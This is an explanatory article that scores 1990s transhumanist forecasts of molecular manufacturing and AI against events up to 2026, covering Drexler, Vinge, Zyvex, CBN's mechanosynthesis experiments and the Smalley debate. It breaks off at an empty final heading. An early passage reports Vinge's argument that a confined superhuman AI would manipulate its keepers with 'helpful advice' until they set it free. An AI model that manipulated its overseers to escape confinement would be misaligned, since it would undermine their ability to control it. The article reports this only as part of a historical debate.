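# How well 1990s transhumanist forecasts of nanotechnology and AI held up

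## Who made these forecasts, and how can they be scored?

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. In the 1990s, several overlapping transhumanist groups, centred in California, argued mainly about machines that would build things molecule by molecule and computers that would think at least as well as people. Some participants predicted when these would arrive. Many of the predicted dates have now passed and can be compared with events up to December 2026, though a fair comparison requires more than checking dates.

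### The people and where they disagreed

K. Eric Drexler gave the movement its idea of nanotechnology. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) was the first book-length account of molecular manufacturing, which means building products by using molecular machines to guide individual molecules into chosen positions. The scheme depends on the assembler, a programmable molecular machine that can build a wide range of structures, perhaps including copies of itself. If it can copy itself, the hard part is building the first one, because the number of assemblers can then grow by doubling. In the same year, Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto to prepare for the technology. According to MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999), about 150 people came to Foresight's first conference in October 1989, and about 300 registered for the one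 in November 1998, including more than 120 from university or government laboratories. Few experimenters in those laboratories believed in assemblers.

The Extropians had wider interests. Max More, a philosopher who had moved to California from Britain, started the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Morrow in 1988, and the two founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Nick Bostrom's *A history of transhumanist thought* describes the institute's email list as perhaps more important than its conferences, though the quality of the posts was very mixed. "Dynamic optimism" was one of the movement's official principles, which may have biased its forecasts. Members also discussed uploads, which are minds that run on a computer as copies of particular brains. To make one, someone would scan a brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan, and run a model of that network on a powerful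 computer.

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, and that progress would then become much faster because such minds could make still better ones. He used "singularity" to mean both the creation of this intelligence and the very rapid change he expected to follow. He described four ways it could happen: AI, large computer networks that "wake up" along with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge and Drexler both expected superhuman machines but disagreed about safety. Drexler thought people could confine such machines, physically or with built-in rules, and use their results.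 Vinge replied that a confined machine that thought a million times faster than the people holding it would eventually give them "helpful advice" that set it free.

Vinge's confidence came partly from Hans Moravec, a roboticist who estimated the computing power of the brain and projected when computers would match it. Vinge reports that most participants at a workshop on thinking machines in August 1992 accepted Moravec's estimate that such hardware was ten to forty years away. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued more generally from trends. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) summarises his "law of accelerating returns", which rests on two feedbacks. Each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, and a method that becomes more cost-effective attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows. Kurzweil thought this acceleration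 was already under way in ordinary technology, whereas Vinge thought that without superhuman minds it would end in a glut of technical riches and no singularity.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson edited *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, among them Drexler, Moravec, More, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, though not Kurzweil. Thirteen did so, Vinge answered them, and the argument moved to the Extropians list for two weeks. In a post to the list, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) granted that superhuman AI might well appear eventually, but he rejected the speed of the changes Vinge predicted. He argued that most people could accept such changes over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected them within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Max More also objected to the timing. Bostrom, a philosopher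 who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association that year, agreed with most of Vinge's picture but not with the idea that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable.

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, was the youngest of them, and he was trying to bring the singularity about. He contributed a half-finished design, *Coding a Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky 1998), to the 1998 discussion. He said he had coined the term "seed AI" for an AI that starts out less able than people but is designed to improve itself until it surpasses them. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) named nanotechnology as the most likely cause of human extinction and wanted AI to be developed first. Foresight hoped to guide nanotechnology into safe use, but Yudkowsky saw it mainly as a reason to develop AI quickly. Bostrom thought it an open question which would come first, and expected either to lead fairly soon to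 the other.

### What would count as a singularity

Bostrom's contribution to the 1998 discussion, available in the selection by Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, separates three claims that people had run together under one word:

- Verticality: at some point technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: someone creates superhuman artificial intelligence.
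- Unpredictability: beyond some point nobody can predict anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom accepted that the first two might well come true together but doubted the last. He argued that if nothing about the world after the singularity is knowable, there is no reason to try to make it go well, because nobody can tell what any present action will lead to. He also predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that the values of whoever built it would do much to determine what it did there.

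If verticality and superintelligence come true but unpredictability fails, one could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge misdescribed its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but it matters for scoring because the answer determines whether the forecast counts as a miss or a hit. A year earlier, on the Extropians list, Dan Clemmensen had defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom (1997) pointed out in *Re: Black Goo* that this definition makes the event relative to an observer. It would not occur for a person who found some way to make a meaningful prediction, even if computing power were exploding.

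The other two claims are easier to test, but still difficult. Hanson proposed measuring progress by something like the growth rate of world product, which would put a number on verticality. In *FAQ: superintelligence*, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most gifted people at nearly everything, from creative work in science to wise judgement and dealing with others. A machine that outdid every mathematician but had no social sense would fail that test, though it might pass a looser one, such as matching what most people do at work.

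Sandberg drew finer distinctions, finding nine meanings of "technological singularity" in use, and credited Bostrom with noticing the main groupings. In one meaning, the rate of progress becomes infinite in a finite time, which hardly anyone has ever believed. In another, which Sandberg traces to the Extropians' own FAQ, the singularity is the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. Two people could therefore both forecast a singularity in 2030 but have opposite expectations for 2031.

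The word "nanotechnology" has the same problem. The Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi coined it in 1974 for very precise machining, and Drexler used it for molecular manufacturing. By the time of *A history of transhumanist thought*, governments and companies were spending billions of dollars on research under that name, and little of it had anything to do with assemblers. Whether a forecast of "nanotechnology by 2010" was right therefore depends on whose definition is used. Even the meaning of "seed AI" drifted within months. In *Re: seed AI*, a mailing-list post from November 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. His correspondent had taken it for a fancy name for artificial life, and wanted to know what it would mean for a program to "understand" anything.

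The fairest rule is to judge forecasters by the tests they set themselves, reading their words in the sense those words had at the time. If a forecaster set no test, the scorer has to supply one and say so.

### Five kinds of forecast

People quote all of the following as "predictions", but they commit their authors to different things.

- A point date names a year. The statistician I. J. Good, whose idea of an "intelligence explosion" Vinge took up, guessed in 1962 that it would come in 1978. A point date is almost certain to be wrong if one reads it exactly, so what matters is the size of the miss.
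- An interval names two limits. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He did not say how surprised, and an interval that holds 60% of someone's belief is a different forecast from one that holds 95%.
- A probability attaches a number to a claim with a deadline. Hanson, in *Idea Futures*, an article in *Extropy*, imagined a coupon that pays one dollar if a person lands on Mars by 2020. If it trades at 23 cents, the market puts the chance at about 23%.
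- A target date is a goal. Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, and wrote in the same breath that this was "not the most likely date".
- A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens first. Bostrom's view that mature nanotechnology would fairly soon lead to superintelligence is an example. Until someone develops such nanotechnology, that forecast is neither right nor wrong.

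Target dates cause the most confusion. Yudkowsky's plan set 2010 as the target for a seed AI. The plan failed, but that is very little evidence of what he thought likely. He chose 2010 because he thought it was probably the deadline for getting ahead of more destructive technologies. That is a forecast about the pace of nanotechnology, and it can be checked, allowing for his remark that AI and nanotechnology might both move more slowly.

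Conditional forecasts can also carry probabilities, and Hanson worked out how a market would show them. A coupon that pays if A happens can be split into two, one that pays if A and B both happen and one that pays if A happens without B. If the original coupon costs 40 cents and the "A and B" coupon costs 30, traders put the chance of B, given A, at 30/40, or 75%. The right combination of coupons lets a trader bet on that figure without also betting on whether A happens. Hanson also wanted every coupon to state the exact claim, any clarifications, the judge and the judging date. The play-money market later known as the Foresight Exchange put much of this into practice, but hardly any of the essays and list posts include anything similar.

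Relative dates need to be converted to calendar years, so "within twenty years" in a 1995 post means by 2015. Vinge mentioned the writer Charles Platt's jibe that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, and gave his own limits as calendar years to avoid the same criticism. Revised forecasts should be scored separately. Good first predicted 1978, then changed his forecast to "within the twentieth century" in 1965 and to 1994, give or take ten years, in 1970, which makes three forecasts to score.

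### Late, never, and the Brier score

An event that has not happened by its forecast date may be late, or it may never happen. Imagine a forecast from 2000 that someone would build an assembler by 2015. If one appears in 2035, the forecaster was right that it was possible but underestimated the wait by 20 years. If chemistry rules out non-biological assemblers, as the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley maintained against Drexler, the forecaster was wrong about what was possible. In December 2026, the missed date alone can't distinguish these cases. Only evidence about the intermediate steps can, including whether anyone has completed the early ones and whether the obstacles seem to need more work or to be insurmountable in principle.

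Vinge was unusual in describing what would happen if the Singularity never came. If single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, he wrote, the computers of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to keep the trend going, and the world would have some very powerful machines but none that would "wake up".

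For forecasts with a probability attached there is a standard measure, the Brier score. Write p for the stated probability and o for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for one forecast is

(p − o)²

and a forecaster's score is the average over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Hanson's invented Mars price will do as an example. Nobody had landed on Mars by the end of 2020, so the 23% forecast scores (0.23 − 0)² = 0.0529. Someone who had said 90% would score 0.81, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a useful mark to beat.

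The measure rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot control the last term. The rest is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction worsens the score on average. One forecast is still weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since an event with a 23% chance happens about one time in four. Judging calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, requires many forecasts about events that do not all depend on one another. If twenty people each gave 80% to a singularity before 2030, their scores would all depend on the same outcome and amount to roughly one piece of evidence.

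Most of the famous forecasts of the 1990s can't be given a Brier score because the forecasters stated no probabilities. Someone could read "I'll be surprised" as 10%, for example, but the score would then depend on who chose the number.

### Gaps in the record

No one has a complete list of what these people predicted, and the surviving forecasts are not a random sample. In the 1998 discussion, for example, Hanson invited 34 people, 13 wrote comments, and the book version has eight authors. Many of the Extropians' list posts survive in a web archive that dates from November 2002, but which ones a reader finds depends on search results and on which threads other people chose to link to. Authors also rewrote their pages in place. The surviving copy of *The Plan to Singularity* dates from April 2001 and opens with a warning that much of it has been obsolete since July 2000.

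Bold forecasts tend to be repeated more than cautious ones, even when they have been misreported. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced well-known AI predictions back to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, found several that people had exaggerated or misreported. A 1970 article in *Life* reported that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". In an example from the 1990s, *Excerpts from The Spike* describes Vinge telling an audience that some fans had formed a "2014 Club", then adding with a smile that the exact day was 13 May 2014. The smile suggests he was joking, but a retelling that left it out would make the date look like a precise forecast that failed.

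The forecasters were also not independent of one another. About 70% of the individual AI forecasts in the collection that Muehlhauser examined came from three sets of people: the earliest AI scientists, the interviewees of one blogger in 2011 and 2012, and a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s. People in such a group read the same essays and borrow the same estimate of the brain's computing power. An error in that estimate could make a dozen of their dates wrong, and several accurate dates may result from one good guess.

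## Did molecular manufacturing arrive when it was forecast?

No, as of December 2026 nobody has built an assembler in Drexler's sense, and all the dates collected below have passed, by anywhere from one year to more than twenty. But the best-known set of forecasts came with a definition of "assembler" so loose that microscopes had arguably met it before any of the dates arrived.

### Five dates in *Wired*

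In August 1995, *Wired* published five researchers' forecasts of when a molecular assembler would arrive. Drexler said 2015, the chemist Robert Birge said 2005, the materials scientist Donald Brenner said 2025, and the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall said 2010. Richard Smalley, later the best-known critic of assemblers, gave the earliest date, 2000. The mean forecast was 2011.

*Wired* also asked about nanocomputers, cell repair, a first commercial product and nanotechnology laws. The assembler matters most because, in Drexler's scheme, it would make the nanocomputers and the repair machines. Nobody has built a nanocomputer or a cell repair machine in Drexler's sense.

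The magazine described an assembler loosely, as a device that rotates and positions single molecules. A scanning tunnelling microscope senses a surface through a tiny electric current between the surface and a fine tip, and the tip can also move atoms and molecules. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, note that such microscopes have been used this way for more than three decades. They cite a 1990 experiment that positioned single atoms and a 1996 experiment that positioned individual molecules at room temperature. All five forecasters were too pessimistic if the 1996 experiment counts, but too optimistic if the device has to be an assembler in Drexler's sense.

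| Forecaster | Date given | Test: positions single molecules (met by 1996) | Test: programmable assembler (not met by 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smalley | 2000 | 4 years too late | at least 26 years too early |
| Birge | 2005 | 9 years too late | at least 21 years too early |
| Hall | 2010 | 14 years too late | at least 16 years too early |
| Drexler | 2015 | 19 years too late | at least 11 years too early |
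| Brenner | 2025 | 29 years too late | at least 1 year too early |
| Mean | 2011 | 15 years too late | at least 15 years too early |

The forecasts rank in opposite order on the two tests. Smalley's date is the best on the loose test and the worst on the strict one, and the reverse is true of Brenner's.

Drexler presumably answered with his own definition in mind, so the strict test is the fair one for him. But the test should not require a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object, because he told Open Philanthropy that his concept does not include one.

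Smalley's forecast is harder to judge. He gave the keynote talk at a Foresight conference in November 1997, and a journalist asked him how long it would be until the field took off. "There's no sensible way of telling right now," he answered, according to Pescovitz in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. He was already describing obstacles to assemblers that he later treated as fatal. Either he had changed his mind within about two years, or his date of 2000 referred to something much more modest than Drexler's machine. The second seems likelier, in which case his forecast was roughly right but has almost no bearing on molecular manufacturing.

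### Drexler's date hardly moved

Drexler was more cautious at first. Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter of the 1991 book he co-wrote, *Unbounding the Future*, called the timetable unpredictable. It said that whether the technology took ten, fifty or a hundred years depended on what people chose to work on.

In 1993 he wrote in *Wired* that trends in miniaturization pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", according to Elon University's database of old technology predictions. He expected devices to shrink to the size of molecules and a million 1993 supercomputers to fit in a pocket. No pocket device of 2015 came close to that.

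Drexler's best-known estimate, "conservative" figures of ten and twenty years, comes from a talk on 21 October 1994 to more than 70 of Foresight's senior associates. Vetter (1994) posted a summary, *10/21/94 Foresight Gathering*, a month later, based largely on another participant's notes. Twenty years is the cautious assumption for someone who wants to rely on the technology, and ten is the cautious assumption for someone who fears that a competitor will get it first. Together they give a range of 2004 to 2014, with no probability attached. Molecular manufacturing did not arrive before 2004, but it had not arrived by 2014 either, and the later date was the one Drexler had offered as safe to rely on.

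In the same talk, he asked anyone who thought the technology was a century away what researchers would be doing between 2035 and 2045 that was so difficult that decades of work would still remain. This argument is weak because it requires sceptics to name the obstacles in advance, and people often learn what the obstacles are only when they reach them. He also asked who in the audience had children under five, and said that those children would probably go through puberty and the singularity at the same time. That implies a date between 2000 and 2010, earlier than his twenty-year figure, though he may have been half joking.

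Drexler also rejected comparisons between nanotechnology and the broken promises of AI and fusion. He said those fields still had fundamental questions to answer, such as what intelligence is, whereas nanotechnology needed only a lot of engineering. AI has since advanced much further than assemblers have, without anyone first settling what intelligence is.

The last of Drexler's dates is second-hand. Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes a 1999 essay in which Yudkowsky wrote, "I believe Drexler is now giving the ballpark figure of 2013." If Yudkowsky remembered correctly, the dates Drexler gave between 1993 and 1999 ran only from 2013 to 2015, excluding the ten-year figure he gave in 1994 as a warning to people worried about competitors. His expected wait therefore shortened as the years passed, as it should if he meant a particular date, rather than staying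 at twenty years. It is a little suspicious, though, that half a decade of laboratory results did not move the date either way. That suggests he based it more on a general picture of technological trends than on progress with any particular step.

Yudkowsky went further and wrote, "My own guess would be no later than 2010." He based his 2010 target for a seed AI on this forecast. He recalled a graph projecting that the smallest material people could manipulate would reach the size of atoms in about 2035, but he thought recent experiments were ahead of it. He correctly noted that researchers could place single atoms with microscopes and had begun to form bonds, and that laboratories could turn any DNA sequence into a protein. He took these separate abilities as a sign that they would soon be combined, and in early 2001 he was still writing that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he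 expected.

### Zyvex's date moved with the calendar

Jim Von Ehr founded Zyvex in Texas in April 1997 to build an assembler, and the Extropians noticed within weeks. Finney (1997) wrote in *Nanotech startup* that two days earlier, on the list, he had called investing in such a company a bad idea. He found no clear timeline on Zyvex's website, though he saw "5+ years" mentioned.

In October 1998 another list member, Randall Randall, wrote that Zyvex's website promised an assembler within five to ten years, or between 2003 and 2008. The site was probably less direct. In January 2000 Damien Broderick, author of *The Spike*, quoted it as giving "a 5-10 year time horizon for its first revenue". But the company also said that its first product would be some type of assembler, so Randall's reading was a fair inference.

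Zyvex described its planned machines in unusual detail. The first might measure one metre by two by two and hold a million positioning devices, each performing 1,000 operations a second. Together they would place a billion molecular building blocks a second, and later generations would place 10¹⁵ and then 10²⁴. Zyvex thought one error in a million placements was a reasonable goal for the first generation, and one in a trillion for a mature system. It acknowledged on its website that getting the chemistry to work sounded hard. By 1999 it had built only a micromanipulator with two small grippers.

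Freitas and Merkle report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that Von Ehr's company received a five-year, $25 million federal award in 2001. By early 2004 the company's website called a high-throughput assembler "a very long-term project". The company had also added a commercial condition to its definition of an assembler, which was now a user-controlled tool that makes molecularly precise three-dimensional structures "in an economically viable manner". Freitas and Merkle write that in March 2004 Von Ehr announced a ten-year plan for a molecular assembler and admitted that the company had had to revise an earlier, more ambitious plan.

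In 1998 the outer limit, as Randall read it, was ten years away, and in 2004 the planned date was still ten years away. In a later interview, reported in Peterson's *Zyvex founder Jim Von Ehr*, Von Ehr expected simple block-like objects within five years and "rudimentary molecular manufacturing systems in operation" by 2020. That date also passed without such systems. A generous scorer might call the laboratory work of 2026 rudimentary molecular manufacturing, which would make the 2020 date six years too early, but the earlier forecasts fail on any reading.

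Zyvex's record is more informative than most because the company was paying people to do the work and could see their progress. It revised its forecasts honestly as it ran into difficulties, but never by enough.

### Hopes and doubts on the Extropians list

In May 1998 Dan Clemmensen, who expected an early singularity, argued on the list that the first useful machine need not be very versatile. He thought people could use an assembler, controlled by an ordinary desktop computer, to build a supercomputer factory that fitted on a desk. A similar "robot factory" could make any simple part out of diamond-like material, such as window panes, bricks or machine parts. He called this "easily achievable" between 2005 and 2015, and thought it would make all existing capital equipment obsolete.

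Greg Burch, a lawyer and a director of the Extropy Institute, replied as a sympathetic sceptic in *Near-Term Scenarios* (1998). He accepted the simple parts but gave them a wider window, from 2005 to 2025. He doubted that anyone would have an "anything box", a machine that makes complex products from nothing but atoms and information, before 2015 at least. His reason, borrowed from Robin Hanson, was that making almost any complex device took a large part of an economy or a very complex living organism, so a box that did the same work would need comparable complexity and coordination. He therefore expected the control software to lag behind the hardware by perhaps a decade.

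Burch was right to doubt the box, but the simple parts haven't appeared either. As of 2026, nobody makes a window pane molecule by molecule. Burch expected the bottleneck to be software and complexity, but the work has so far stalled at an earlier stage, the chemistry of making the parts. He was the more cautious of the two but still too optimistic, and we don't yet know by how many years.

So few list members seriously doubted the predictions for molecular nanotechnology that in September 1996 one asked whether anyone besides a single named sceptic disbelieved them. Damien Sullivan answered that he doubted useful general assemblers would come "soon". He admitted he had no strong arguments, "just a concern" that the engineering problems might turn out much harder than people expected. His remark gave no date, so it can't be scored, but it describes what happened better than any of the dated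 forecasts do.

Randall had remarked that the people who knew most about nanotechnology predicted the shortest waits. Linksvayer (1998) joked in reply that if nanotechnology was anything like software, its developers would be 90% finished in ten years, "and the other 90% will take 90 years". He also noticed that traders on the play-money exchange gave low odds to the two nanotechnology claims due by 2000.

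| Forecaster and year | What was to exist | Latest date | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1994 | Nanotechnology one can rely on | 2014 | Missed by at least 12 years |
| Drexler, 1999, as Yudkowsky recalled | Nanotechnology, as a "ballpark" | 2013 | Missed by at least 13 years |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Nanotechnology | 2010 | Missed by at least 16 years |
| Zyvex, 1998, as Randall read it | An assembler | 2008 | Missed by at least 18 years |
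| Zyvex, 2004 | An assembler | 2014 | Missed by at least 12 years |
| Clemmensen, 1998 | A factory for diamond-like parts | 2015 | Missed by at least 11 years |
| Burch, 1998 | Large parts made at the molecular level | 2025 | Missed by at least 1 year |
| Burch, 1998 | No "anything box" before 2015 | – | Correct |

These misses are minimums, and they will grow by a year every year until somebody builds the thing.

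### Building bond by bond in 2026

The laboratory work closest to Drexler's proposal is mechanosynthesis, which forms chemical bonds by mechanically bringing reactive molecules together at chosen places. Until recently, the nearest practical technique was hydrogen lithography. A chemist covers a silicon surface with a single layer of hydrogen atoms, then uses electrons from a microscope tip to knock off chosen atoms, leaving reactive spots where other substances can attach. Researchers use this technique to place the single phosphorus atoms that serve as the cores of experimental quantum computers. Joseph Lyding wrote in *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) that, thirty years after its invention, hydrogen lithography was still the only fabrication tool with atomic resolution for silicon surfaces.

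According to *Constant di/dz Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2024), the technique's precise mode draws lines 0.768 nanometres wide with atomically sharp edges, but removes the hydrogen much less reliably than a coarser mode whose lines are 4 to 5 nanometres wide. Both modes only mark a surface, and building upwards takes further chemistry.

A Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, has now gone beyond this. According to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, on the website of one of the company's principal scientists, it grew out of Nanofactory Corporation, which a banknote printer bought in 2017. Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, two of the most persistent advocates of Drexler's programme, have co-written papers for the company.

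CBN reverses the usual arrangement of a scanning tunneling microscope, in which a sharp tip works on a flat surface. Its moving probe carries a flat silicon chip, which is the workpiece, and the tools are single molecules standing on the surface opposite. Each tool has three legs, a rigid cage of atoms, and a pair of carbon atoms at the top, capped by a protective iodine atom. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues used this arrangement to pull single hydrogen atoms off the chip (*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, December 2025).

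Adding atoms came in May 2026. Cowie and colleagues cooled everything to 4 degrees above absolute zero in a very high vacuum and worked through these steps:

1. Knock two hydrogen atoms off the chip with voltage pulses, leaving two reactive silicon atoms.
2. Strip the iodine from a tool molecule, away from the building site, to expose its carbon pair.
3. Line up the tool with the two silicon atoms and switch off the voltage, so that only mechanical force acts.
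4. Push chip and tool together and pull them apart again, going 50 picometres deeper each time and taking an image after each attempt, until the tool's appearance changes.
5. Move to a fresh tool molecule and use it to inspect the result.

When the carbon pair touches the silicon, a bond forms. As the chip retreats, the bond between the carbon and the tool breaks first, and the pair settles across the gap between two rows of silicon atoms.

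The first carbon pair landed correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. Placing a second pair beside it worked in 71 of 73. The team then added another pair on top of each, making two chains of four carbon atoms, and those steps worked in 45 of 49 and 27 of 32 attempts. Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70% chance of finishing the eight-atom structure without a fault. The largest pattern was an X of 18 carbon atoms.

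Removing silicon atoms can be more reliable still. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the carbon-carrying tool on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team then redesigned the tool to remove silicon, replacing the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom and shortening the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. The team used it to cut an L-shaped pattern about ten atoms in size, and in one case went back and removed a stray atom, a first small instance of error correction. Everyone on the team works or has worked for CBN, which has filed patents on the method and keeps the underlying data proprietary, though academics may ask to see it.

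These results are a real advance on the 1990s. According to Vetter, Merkle said at the 1994 Foresight meeting that four tools would be enough to build almost any rigid hydrocarbon structure: one to remove hydrogen, one to add it, one to insert a single carbon group and one to deposit carbon in pairs. All four then existed only as designs and computer models. CBN has now demonstrated the tools for removing hydrogen and depositing carbon pairs, though on silicon rather than the diamond-like materials Merkle had in mind.

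### How far that is from an assembler

Reliability is the easiest gap to measure. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, the chance of completing 100 steps in a row is less than one in a thousand. That 7% error rate is about 70,000 times the one in a million that Zyvex wanted from its first machine. Even 163 successes in 163 attempts are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. Error correction can make up for some of this, but a person currently has to recognise the fault in an image and decide what to do about it.

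The gap in speed is much larger. Neither of the 2026 papers gives a building rate, but the procedure is plainly slow, because the operator takes an image after every small advance and each tool molecule delivers its carbon only once. Even at one carbon pair a second, far faster than in these experiments, building a gram of carbon would take about 800 trillion years. Drexler's *Nanosystems* assumed more than a million operations a second from each device, with vast numbers of devices working in parallel. In his 1994 talk, he described a one-kilogram manufacturing system that would make a kilogram of products every hour.

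Smalley pointed out in 1997 that the promise of abundance depended on assemblers being about a micrometre across, so that billions would fit in a coffee cup. If each one took up a cubic centimetre and handled one atom at a time, he said, a cupful of them would take years to make anything. CBN's tool molecules are tiny, but the machine that moves them is a full-sized laboratory microscope, which cannot build another microscope.

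A manufacturing system would also need many different reactions and specialised tools, automation, and a way to make all the parts work together. *Mechanosynthesis*, an essay on a site about biostasis (the preservation of bodies for later revival), lists these needs and adds that Drexler never denied them. Automation has begun. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that manipulates individual molecules. In 1994 Drexler proposed a replicating assembler with about 100 moving parts as a good intermediate goal, but nobody has built any replicating assembler.

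### DNA machines and designed proteins

Chemists can avoid the speed problem by letting molecules assemble themselves. In DNA origami, short strands of DNA bind to chosen stretches of one long strand and pull it into a designed shape, often about 100 nanometres across. One test tube can produce billions of copies in hours or days, though some misfold or lack a strand. Designers can control positions to within a few nanometres, whereas Open Philanthropy lists 0.1-nanometre precision among the goals of Drexler's scheme. Researchers have also made DNA hinges, arms and walkers that move and carry small cargoes. These devices handle parts that ordinary chemistry has already made, and they cannot form arbitrary chemical bonds on command.

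The ribosome, the structure in every cell that makes proteins, comes closer. It follows a genetic program and joins amino acids one at a time. In bacteria it adds roughly ten to twenty a second and makes about one mistake in every thousand to ten thousand. That is faster and more accurate than anything CBN has done, and a living cell copies its ribosomes along with everything else. But a ribosome can make only chains of amino acids, which then have to fold into something useful.

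Protein folding was the obstacle in 1994. At the same Foresight meeting, the programmer Ted Kaehler said that people could make proteins but were poor at designing them, whereas they could design Merkle's molecular bearings but not make them. The first half of that has changed. AI systems now design new proteins that fold as intended, although many designs still fail in the laboratory, so researchers have to make and test a batch to find the good ones. Drexler, in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, welcomes this work and stresses that atomically precise structures can be built without picking up and placing individual atoms. This departs from his earlier position less than it may seem to, because he proposed protein engineering as the route in his first paper on the subject, in 1981.

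*Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) counts folded DNA and designed proteins among the foundations that now exist, but still calls the molecular nanofactory a long-term goal. The missing step on the route through DNA and proteins is a designed molecular machine that takes instructions and builds stiffer, more capable machines from other materials.

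## Why did molecular manufacturing not arrive?

The most likely reason is that nobody found an affordable series of steps from ordinary chemistry to an assembler. Two other popular explanations are partly true but fit the record less well. Smalley and several other chemists thought assemblers were impossible, while Drexler and his allies blamed the US government for spending its nanotechnology budget on other things.

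Each explanation implies a different mistake by the forecasters. If assemblers are impossible, they were wrong about the science, and their forecasts will never come true. If a route to building assemblers was missing, they may have been right that assemblers could exist but wrong to infer from this when they would. If only the money was missing, their dates were conditional on funding, and their mistake was about politics. Ralph Merkle made his date explicitly conditional. He expected real results in perhaps twenty years if people made the right decisions, according to *Nanotech*, Platt's (1993) survey of laboratories for *Wired*.

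### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley started out as an admirer. According to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, he gave Drexler's books to the governors of Rice University, where he worked, and hoped to make two carbon nanotubes into opposing "nanofingers" that could pick things up. By November 1997 he was telling Pescovitz that an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky. He published the argument in September 2001, in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, under a subtitle that gave the arrival date of Drexler's robots as "never". Finney, who posted excerpts to a mailing list when his copy came, thought there was nothing in it for people who already knew Smalley's criticisms. The argument goes like this:

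1. Chemical bonds are not independent of one another. The electrons that hold an atom in place respond to the position and identity of every atom nearby.
2. A machine that adds one atom must therefore control the neighbouring atoms too. In 1997 Smalley put their number at 10 to 20, each free to move in three directions, which makes up to 60 motions to control at once.
3. Each of those atoms needs its own manipulator arm.
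4. The reaction takes place in a space about a nanometre across. The arms consist of atoms as well, so there is no room for them all. This is the fat fingers problem.
5. An atom will stick to the arm that carries it, so the arm often can't release it in the right spot. This is the sticky fingers problem.

The argument fails at step 3. Atoms in a molecule already hold one another in place, so a machine that brings two reactive molecules together correctly doesn't have to grip every atom in them. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers. Drexler made this point in an open letter of April 2003, writing that since 1981 he had proposed positioning reactive molecules, not individual atoms. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented the letter that December, with Smalley's answer and one more letter from each man.

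Drexler was right about his technical papers, but his popular writing had encouraged the mistake. Simson Garfinkel's *Critique of Nanotechnology* (1990) had raised a version of the sticky fingers problem thirteen years earlier. Garfinkel, a science journalist who had studied chemistry at MIT, pointed out that a lone atom would cling to a robot arm, and that removing it might take more energy than the machine had. Drexler replied that assemblers would mostly not work atom by atom, and admitted that his language had sometimes suggested they would.

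Smalley also knew of a way round his own objection. In 1997 he said that the finger would need a catalyst or enzyme at its tip, "and then I think you can do it". There was experimental evidence too. In 2000, a year before Smalley wrote "never", researchers used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. The US National Research Council's review of the field, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), cites the experiment.

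### What the 2003 exchange left open

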